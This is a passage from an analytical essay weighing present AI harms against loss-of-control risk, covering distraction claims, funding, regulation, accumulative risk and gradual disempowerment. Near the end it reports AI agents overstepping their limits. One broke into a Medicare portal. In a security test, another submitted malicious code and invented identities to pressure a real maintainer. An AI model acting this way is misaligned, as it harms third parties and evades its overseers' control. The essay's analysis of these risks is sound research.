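Most of these doubts concern people who would never be born, so they do little to weaken the severity objection. Jones gives future generations no weight in his main calculation. When he adds a future population the size of the present one, the best level of spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments should not adopt a leading longtermist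 argument, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. The severity objection is therefore easier to defend when it is based only on harm to the living.

Counting future people also makes some results of careless or malicious use look much worse. A permanent tyranny, for example, would harm every later generation. The comparison with extinction would then depend on how likely each outcome is and on whether life under that tyranny would be better than no life.

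## Whether the two concerns compete for attention, money and law

Premise 5 of the critics' argument is that attention, money and law are limited, so one danger must come first. They are limited, but the two concerns don't necessarily compete for them. An hour that a minister spends on extinction takes time away from the harms of weak AI only if the minister would otherwise have spent it on a problem like faulty benefits systems, rather than on something unrelated like fisheries.

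### The distraction argument

The best-known defence of premise 5 is the distraction argument, the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention and resources away from the harm AI does now. The 2023 editorial in *Nature* made it prominent, and some legislators soon agreed. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

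Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument in two steps. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- it lets technology executives dominate the debate on AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves;
- it lets AI companies keep public discussion on future risks;
- it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

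The second step is that a discussion with these effects distracts people from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the claim that concern about AGI distracts from the harms of current AI. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains that better than talk of extinction does. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, even though they played down the risks. AI companies also talk about present problems. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, Google's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. That year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

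They reply to the second step that attention isn't always fixed, since worry about one AI risk can lead people to notice others. They allow for some distraction. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, which might do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The paper's legal examples are now out of date. In September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on catastrophic risks that requires developers of the largest models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Two weeks later he signed another that requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. So legislators now write laws with future AI in mind, but in California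 this hasn't stopped them from regulating chatbots that people already use.

The objections barely apply to the version of the argument that Lennard made in September 2026. She argues that talk of extinction is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. She doesn't say that fear of extinction caused the AI boom, and she sets aside whether executives believe their own warnings. A company can take advantage of a discussion it did nothing to start. But Lennard doesn't identify a regulation or investigation that failed because of the warnings, and the opposition to data centres and classroom AI that she describes was growing at the time.

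Serazio complains in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that warnings of extinction also advertise how powerful the technology is. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people suspected that Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk was such a pitch, because it came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. If the warnings were a sales pitch, they had little early success. AI shares fell in the days that followed, as Lennard acknowledges, though shares fall for many reasons.

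Marcus partly blames such talk for the AI companies' power and says it has also made them richer. He writes that whenever people warn that AI will kill everyone, venture capitalists invest billions more. He gives no evidence that the warnings caused the investment, and the companies' products are a simpler explanation. There is better evidence that fear of AI helped create some of these companies. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they feared what others might do with advanced AI, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI partly over safety. Without those fears, there might be two fewer companies competing to build advanced AI. That would be a serious harm from worrying about extinction, but a different one from distraction.

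Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, makes a milder complaint. In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), he says that people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but that he also worries about "1,000 other things". He wants governments to encourage companies to use AI to help workers rather than replace them. He fears that nobody will discuss this if the panic is all about extinction, a claim that can be tested, unlike one about executives' motives.

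### What warnings do to other worries

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate problems such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

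The table shows how reading about existential threats changed the average ratings.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would matter | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so a few were bound to look true by chance. After they corrected for this, only the effects of +0.28, +0.25 and +0.18 were clearly different from zero. The headlines made people slightly more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, and perhaps also that it could cause immediate harm. The −0.42 effect was in the opposite direction and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it did not recur in the third study, which was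 larger. Participants also considered immediate harm more likely than existential harm.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, in which people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias. It has less bearing on Mollick's complaint. The participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the public has had years of such headlines. Participants could also give every danger a high rating, whereas front pages and parliamentary timetables have limited space. The study tested neither editors nor legislators. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Emma Hoes is careful to say that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

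When the study appeared, Arvind Narayanan said he had been wrong to find the distraction argument convincing. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the individual opinions that the study measured from campaigning groups' influence on policy, and he thought the argument had failed on policy too. In his view, the AI safety and AI ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts since 2023, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

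Governments' behaviour in 2023 mostly fits Narayanan's view. President Biden's executive order on AI came five months after the extinction statement, and it dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as the most dangerous models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 for reasons unrelated to existential risk. The summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023 supports the critics better. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth combined democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers argued that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with bias and misinformation. Summits normally focus on some problems over others, but ministers have limited time at them, so discussing catastrophe leaves less time for other harms.

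Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis in which Grunewald found that Google searches about AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew while extinction was in the news. This is weak evidence, because interest in all AI topics was rising, and searches about ethics might have grown faster without the extinction debate.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) made messages about AI compete by showing 1,063 Americans four at a time, from a set of 18, and asking which was the most compelling and which the least. Each person did this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. The result held fairly widely, although people aged 18 to 24 put existential risk fourth out of six themes.

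Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy groups and are worried about extinction. They recommend that campaigners talk about jobs and children instead, because public pressure over these could produce rules that reduce the larger risks as well. They also found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when reports spread of teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. If they are right, extinction interests too few people to distract the public much from other concerns, and the people most afraid of it have reason to draw attention to present harm.

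Their test took place in October 2025, and extinction attracted far more interest in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Even then, it didn't replace older complaints. Axios notes that Americans had already been souring on AI because of jobs, power bills and data centres. Franzen cites a poll from that month whose figures imply that at least 44% of respondents expected both heavy job losses and a danger to human survival.

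### Two research fields that seldom meet

Researchers are much more divided than the public. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers. Half came from the two main conferences on AI ethics, which studies matters such as discrimination and accountability, and half from AI safety, which studies how to make capable systems reliable and keep them under control. They used a language model to score each paper on how seriously it discussed the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas, and checked 272 papers themselves.

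The label "disengaged" covers 95.4% of the papers, but it is slightly misleading because it includes papers that mention the other field in passing. About 25% of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers refer to the other field at all. Only 32 papers, fewer than 1%, reject the other field's concerns outright, and outright rejection is over four times as common in ethics as in safety.

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics also mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship at 12 conferences and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. They also report that safety researchers complain in return that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague for an engineer to build into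 a model.

Neither study shows that the fields compete. Dentists and heart surgeons seldom write papers together, but that does not mean dentistry takes money from heart patients. Evidence of competition would be one field shrinking as the other grew.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) comes closer to testing this. Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. But ethics kept its share of about 5% to 7%, and because the conferences were expanding, the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213. Safety research didn't drive ethics research out. It may still have attracted students who would otherwise have chosen ethics, but a count of papers can't show whether it did.

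Silva and Oduro are more concerned about what the safety papers leave out. Only 11% of the 2,182 safety papers mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, and none mention Black communities. Among ethics papers, 78% mention such harm. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that some of this follows from their definitions, because they count most research on social bias as ethics. They therefore also looked at all 254 papers that focused on race, regardless of field, and found only three that described racial harm in the language of safety.

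They found that only 28 of the safety papers are mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks, and they conclude that the field hardly studies the catastrophes it warns about. That goes too far, because many researchers who study how models work internally, or how to train them, hope to prevent those catastrophes, and much safety research never appears at conferences. But the figures do suggest that a lot of safety research is useful for present systems too. For example, 422 of the papers are about red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find out how it can go wrong.

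The strongest evidence for the critics in this study concerns company policy. Most large developers have published frameworks that set out when a model needs extra safeguards. According to Silva and Oduro, these frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but most have no threshold for discrimination. They name NVIDIA's and Cohere's as exceptions. A model that helps design a pathogen can therefore trigger extra safeguards, while one that unfairly rejects older applicants at thousands of employers usually can't. But without the fear of catastrophe, companies might have written no frameworks at all, rather than ones about discrimination.

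### Who pays for what

The two fields get their money largely from different donors. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a programme that will spend $500 million over five years on AI's effects on democracy, work, education and similar subjects. Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025. The British government's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research that July.

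These are individual programmes, so they don't show which field is better funded. Safety also gets money from AI companies, which usually don't publish what they spend on it. Marcus guesses that people worried about extinction have raised close to a billion dollars, perhaps more.

Donors kept funding ethics research after the risk of AI causing human extinction became news. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. A donor who wants to reduce discrimination has little reason to switch to preventing extinction, and vice versa. The two concerns are more likely to compete for public research grants and for young researchers, who can work in only one field at a time.

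Inside companies, the two kinds of work share a budget, but product development may compete with both more than they compete with each other. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023. OpenAI dissolved its team working on controlling superintelligence in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. The sums involved are also tiny by the industry's standards. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent around $400 billion on data centres and other capital in 2025, about 400 times Marcus's guess for everything the extinction movement has ever raised. Campaigners for either cause would do better to seek money from the industry than to compete for the other's funds.

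### Which remedies conflict

The case for a real conflict is stronger in law, because a rule that reduces one danger can increase the other. Seven remedies come up most often:

| Remedy | Effect on careless use | Effect on loss of control | Effect on large firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | Strong, if victims can prove their case | Some, but no company could pay for a catastrophe | Easier for them to insure than for small rivals |
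| Right to appeal a decision | Strong | Almost none | Small |
| Bans on particular uses | Strong where someone enforces them | Some, if they keep AI out of weapons and vital systems | Small |
| Antitrust | Limits private power | May intensify racing | Weakens them |
| Licensing of large models | Little, since most harmful systems are small | Strong, if inspectors can judge the models | May entrench them |
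| Limits on open release | Reduces misuse by outsiders | Keeps models where someone can switch them off | May entrench them |
| Pauses in development | None on systems already in use | Buys time | Depends on who has to pause |

The first three remedies create little conflict between the two concerns. Liability is useful against both dangers, although it gets weaker as the possible harm grows. A company worth $10 billion that risks a $1 trillion disaster can lose at most $10 billion, so it has a financial reason to consider only 1% of the loss. Compulsory insurance could help with large disasters, but preventing extinction would require rules that apply before the harm happens, because nobody would be left to sue afterward.

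Antitrust is harder to reconcile with safety. Breaking up a dominant AI company would reduce its power over customers and governments, but it might create several companies, each under pressure to release models before they are ready. Competition law can also make it harder to slow down, because courts may treat an agreement between rivals to hold back products as illegal. This is one reason companies that say they want to slow down ask governments to act. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development, according to Fortune (2026).

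Licensing would burden small companies more than large ones. If a licence costs $20 million a year to obtain and keep, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $20 million would spend all of it. Legislators can reduce this effect by exempting small firms. California, for example, reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Critics of careless use would still gain little, because a licence for large models would not have covered Robodebt.

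The sharpest disagreement is over open release, publishing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that anyone can run it. Many safety researchers want limits on this because nobody can recall a published model or switch off every copy. But if only a few companies hold the best models, everyone else depends on their prices and terms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say the main disagreement here is about how much control over AI should be centralised, and they quote Sayash Kapoor and colleagues' view that open models are "likely essential" protection against companies changing their strategy. One compromise would be to delay the release of only the most capable models until outsiders have tested them, but the testers would then have considerable power.

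A pause in AI development would not directly help a benefits claimant whose payments have stopped, since the benefits office could keep using its old software. It might help indirectly by giving courts and regulators time to catch up. It could also protect the leading companies from new competitors, or let competitors catch up if only the leaders had to stop. Senator Bernie Sanders, a longstanding critic of the power of billionaires, has proposed a ban on superintelligence, Axios reports. He had already called for a moratorium on new data centres, which appeals both to people worried about electricity bills and to people worried about extinction. People with such different concerns can more easily agree to stop something than agree on how to run it.

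Technical safeguards can conflict as well. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite findings that methods for removing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups, and a proof that it is harder to make a model both private and robust to attack than to achieve either alone. Silva and Oduro mention studies in which toxicity filters and alignment training harmed speakers of African American English. Developers can test for such effects, but the separation between the two fields makes them less likely to think of doing so.

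### What legislators have done so far

The European Union's AI Act covers both dangers. Since February 2025 it has banned certain uses, such as predicting that someone will commit a crime based only on their personal profile. Since August 2025 developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control. The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and welfare decisions, would do the most for people harmed by careless use. They were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these uses until December 2027 at the latest. The rules on catastrophic risk therefore came first, but fear of extinction doesn't seem to have played any part in the delay. The Commission proposed it because technical standards weren't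 ready and it wanted to reduce the burden on business.

According to a May 2026 commentary in Fortune, which Marcus co-wrote, there were 1,200 AI bills in the United States. Congress has passed little AI legislation, though a federal law of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Most other rules come from the states. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI in 2024 but postponed it the following year after businesses complained about the cost. In December 2025, New York followed California with a law on the largest models, based on the bill by Alex Bores that made him a target of the industry's campaign spending.

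State laws on AI's present harms and state laws on catastrophic risk have the same opponents. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, which would have blocked Colorado's rules on discrimination along with rules on catastrophic risk. Child-safety campaigners, state officials from both parties and people worried about extinction all objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A federal ban on state laws is a much bigger obstacle to people worried about either danger than the other group's priorities are.

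Britain may be a better example of one concern delaying the other. In November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement under which humans would always keep control of AI. It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, and Britain plans to pursue it while it leads the G20 in 2027. If the agreement applies to ordinary systems, oversight and independent checks could protect benefits claimants and also guard against loss of control. But Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. If that bill would give people new rights to challenge automated decisions, and it has to wait years for the G20 to agree, people in Britain will go without those rights in the meantime because their government put the larger danger first.

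## Whether the two dangers are separate

Anyone who ranks careless use against loss of control assumes that a government could deal with one and leave most of the other untouched. That assumption is wrong if today's damage can build up into a catastrophe, if people can lose control simply by handing more and more of their work to AI, or if the same carelessness causes both dangers.

### Damage that builds up

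Most writers on existential risk imagine a single terrible event. For Toby Ord, an existential catastrophe is by definition the decisive moment at which humanity fails. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another route, which she calls accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each greenhouse gas emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

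The damage grows through feedback loops. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Kasirzadeh's main illustration, which doesn't require a superintelligence, is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, forged videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and criminals have hijacked household devices in large numbers. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

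If this could happen, critics of careless use would have an answer to the severity objection, because violated rights and lost livelihoods could be steps towards an existential catastrophe. But the story has no probabilities attached, and blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. For the argument to work, the earlier damage must be the reason nobody could recover from them. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but it is poor evidence that the damage lasts, since the world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020 and more than made up the loss the following year.

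Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make a more modest claim. They argue that existing AI can be a risk factor, which means that it can make an existential catastrophe more likely, or harder to respond to, without being one itself. They describe several ways this could happen:

- **Nuclear war:** a race to develop AI increases tension between nuclear powers, and changes in cyberwarfare could make a first strike more likely.
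- **Pandemics:** social media algorithms spread false claims about vaccines, and AI tools for biology could help someone design a pathogen.
- **Climate change:** misinformation delays action, and training AI uses a lot of energy.
- **Permanent tyranny:** AI surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely.
- **AGI:** developers who are racing one another neglect safety, and may still be doing so when they build an AGI.

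Even a small increase in such risks could matter a great deal. Suppose nuclear war has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone this century, and tension over AI raises this by a tenth. The increase is 1 in 10,000, or 800,000 expected deaths. However, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate the size of these effects, and they deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits. If AI speeds up vaccine development, for example, it could lower the overall risk from pandemics.

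Only the last item on their list involves AI escaping control. The others show that careless use could contribute to extinction, which supports the critics' argument, but they don't show that the two dangers are the same problem. Kasirzadeh herself recommends different institutions for sudden and accumulative risks. She wants central, international oversight of the most advanced AI, and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share data about accumulating damage. A government would still have to decide how much to spend on each.

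### Losing control without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) connects the two dangers more closely. Its title refers to the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation. The paper starts from the observation that institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and institutions also need people to work, pay taxes and fight, so they can't neglect people completely. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

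In the economy, competition pushes companies to replace people with AI. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that lets AI make faster decisions. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people to hire. As wages shrink as a share of all income, people have less influence over what the economy produces, even if they don't become poorer. If human incomes doubled while the economy grew twentyfold, people could buy twice as much as before, but their share of all income would fall to a tenth of what it was. In a worse scenario, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford basic necessities.

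A government that taxes the profits of AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens educated or content than one that taxes wages. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that live on oil revenue, which can give their citizens less attention. Such a government would also no longer need soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to choose which laws to pass and to interpret existing ones. The laws could become too complicated for anyone to follow without AI.

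Culture changes for a similar reason. A harmful ideology has always needed human followers, so one that destroyed its followers usually died out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read content could keep such an ideology going without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues see an early, mostly harmless example in "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts entered the training data of later models. A model that Meta released in 2024 would imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

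Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the government shared out the AI companies' profits, it would solve the economic problem but worsen the political one, because citizens would depend on the government for their income when the government no longer depended on them.

Each of these AI systems may do exactly what its user asks, but by the end of the process people can no longer correct the system as a whole, which is a loss of control. Gradual disempowerment would therefore begin with ordinary use of AI and end in the outcome that people who fear AGI want to prevent. It is also hard to call anyone involved irresponsible. A company that refuses to adopt AI goes bankrupt without changing the outcome, so adopting it would not count as negligent under the negligence test.

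The weakest step in this argument is from workers losing influence to humanity losing it. AI companies have shareholders, and as long as courts protect their property, the profits go to people. If only the owners keep their influence, the result is a concentration of power, which calls for different remedies. Kulveit and colleagues think owners could lose control too, because AI will make too many decisions too quickly for anyone to oversee. Their forecast is about AI that can replace people in almost every role, so critics who think such AI is far off can't use it to show that today's systems are dangerous.

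*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Leading developers typically test their models for abilities that could lead to the sudden kind. These tests would probably miss the gradual kind, which depends on how many decisions people hand over to AI rather than on any one model's behaviour.

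### Whether societies repair the damage

In August 2026, the philosopher Petr Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticised Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for describing societies that move towards disaster with little resistance. He argues that the feedback loops they describe only make things worse, whereas real societies also react in ways that slow or reverse harmful trends. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers may be better placed to organise because many are highly skilled professionals.

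He also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government has much tighter control over how companies use AI. The "global and permanent" disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would have to overcome all of these institutions. Finally, people can react to a danger before it arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of superhuman AI changes society enough to redirect the technology, perhaps even preventing superhuman AI.

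The criticism is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries, and to Kulveit and colleagues, who explain why AI-equipped police might make protest ineffective. But Jedlička is right that neither paper examines resistance in much depth. His own argument also has a gap, because resistance doesn't always repair the damage. The machine-breakers lost, and riots are part of the collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Jedlička expects conflict rather than a happy ending. He concedes that societies have escaped technological traps so far, but warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a danger only by its survivors. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before people revolt.

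To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to measure how fast harm is repaired as well as how much is done. Suppose automated systems in two countries each wrongly cut off benefits to 10,000 people a year. In the first country, tribunals can correct 12,000 cases a year, so they keep up. In the second, they can correct only 8,000, so the backlog grows by 2,000 a year and reaches 20,000 after a decade. A count of incidents would not show this difference, because the number of new errors is the same in both countries. If the backlog also drives tribunal staff to resign, it will grow faster every year, which is the kind of feedback loop Kasirzadeh fears.

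The view that damage is accumulating would gain support if corrections took longer each year, or if a failure in one field, such as benefits, made failures in another, such as elections, more likely. Ecologists have found that lakes and other natural systems often recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, and researchers could look for the same sign in institutions. Kasirzadeh lists the search for such warning signals as an open problem. For gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the share of popular content that people still create. Both gradual scenarios would look less likely if AI use spread while corrections got faster and people kept their influence over these decisions.

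The best-documented cases so far are examples of slow repair. Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan all stopped the schemes that had harmed people and paid compensation, though many Dutch parents are still waiting. That counts against the idea that the damage is already irreversible. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if a government faced twenty such scandals at once, and money doesn't necessarily restore trust. Researchers would also have to separate AI's effects from other causes, since trust in many governments was falling before AI was in wide use. The differences between countries that Jedlička describes could help, because researchers could compare places with similar systems but stronger or weaker courts.

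### Two incidents from 2026

A third connection is that the same carelessness may cause both dangers. A company that skips precautions to beat its rivals may harm people now and also fail to notice that a more capable system is escaping its control. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 seem to fit this description.

On 18 June an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026), and Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that it opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI discovered the breach only in mid-August, while reviewing older activity because of the Hugging Face attack. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI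 told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a public inbox. Staff read the email the next day but did not tell the national cybersecurity agency until 15 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays within the government. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

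The second incident happened during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the same cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, contained the incident within about an hour of discovering what had happened, and said that no harm resulted.

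There is a strong case that people were careless in both incidents. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off safeguards against hacking, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the various incidents of that summer had different causes, but that nobody was monitoring the agents in any of them. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation company Apollo Research, defended AISI's experiment in the same Scientific American article as "good science and reasonable practice", though he had a reservation about the monitoring.

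The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, gives a similar explanation of the Hugging Face attack. He writes that millions of programmers use AI agents with few problems, but that OpenAI gave its agents dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran many of them without adequate barriers because it badly wanted a good result on a hacking test. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway and hoping one finishes the course without crashing. Newport thinks superintelligence is many innovations away and may be impossible, but he blames the pursuit of it for the recklessness, since people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race worry less about the damage they do on the way. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

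Andrew Yoon, a researcher at the non-profit CivAI, thought the British test suggested instead that Anthropic understands and controls its models less well than it believes. He told CTech that Mythos had acted deceptively even though it seemed to know its target was a real person. AISI said it didn't yet know when the agent understood that its actions were real, and according to The Record it asked people to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance".

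How worrying the incident is depends largely on what Mythos believed. In four earlier incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. An agent that attacks a target it believes is fake may have no tendency to attack real ones. It is unclear whether Mythos also believed its targets were fake. AISI had connected the models to the internet on purpose, but an agent can know that it is online and still think the people it finds there are part of the exercise. If Mythos thought so, the incident reveals little about how it would treat people it knew to be real, but if Yoon is right, the incident is much more worrying.

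The two explanations are compatible. If a zookeeper leaves a gate open and a tiger attacks a visitor, the keeper's negligence explains how the tiger got out but not why it attacked. Negligence also requires foreseeable harm, so anyone who calls these tests negligent has to accept that it was foreseeable that such agents would attack people without being told to.

Both incidents are best described as careless deployment that led to a brief, local failure of control. Neither was a full loss of control, because people could still stop the agents once they knew about them. But in the Australian case OpenAI took about two months to find out, and a more capable agent could do much more in that time.

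The incidents are good evidence that carelessness can cause both dangers, and better monitoring would reduce both here. But the dangers only partly overlap. Monitoring AI agents would not have helped the victims of Robodebt, because the problem there was a government policy, and a right to appeal benefit decisions would not have kept OpenAI's agent out of the Medicare portal.

### The argument from human frailty

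Some critics go further and argue that if people caused fewer problems through carelessness, greed and ignorance, there would be little need to study AI takeover at all. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty and set it out in steps:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only if some human failing contributes.
2. If so, people can reduce that risk by reducing the relevant failings.
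3. People therefore can reduce it in this way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce those failings anyway.
5. If steps 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios that involve AGI or an AI takeover.

Both individuals and organisations have these failings. A designer may use poor data, a user may trust a system too much, and a regulator may favour one interest group. Swoboda and colleagues agree that many serious risks from AI would shrink if people dealt with such failings, and they think this is a useful reason to regulate AI. But they don't think the argument establishes its conclusion.

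Critics question the first step with the example of researchers who work separately, each behaving sensibly, but whose results become dangerous in combination. Gradual disempowerment may be another example, since it can happen without any company acting unreasonably. A defender could reply that failing to coordinate is also a human failing. But if every harm from technology counts as a human failing, the advice to reduce human failings is too broad to act on. The defender then has to specify which failings matter for AI, and finding that out may require the research on takeover that is unnecessary according to the argument. AISI's tests of how well agents could hack, for instance, led it to discover that they would take unauthorised actions against real people.

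Reducing carelessness can also fail to reduce the risk enough. Suppose that any one of 500 companies could cause a catastrophe by being careless, and that each has an independent 1% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is over 99%. Halving each company's chance lowers the total only to about 92%. When a single mistake is enough, people have to eliminate nearly all mistakes or make each one less dangerous, for example by building systems that don't seek control when someone makes a mistake.

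Swoboda and colleagues add that people usually learn from accidents how to handle a technology better, but they might get only one chance to deal with a superintelligence. Some human failings may also be impossible to fix in time. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award, disagree so completely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong. If such experts can misjudge AI that badly, it would be risky to rely on everyone else's good judgement to keep it under control.
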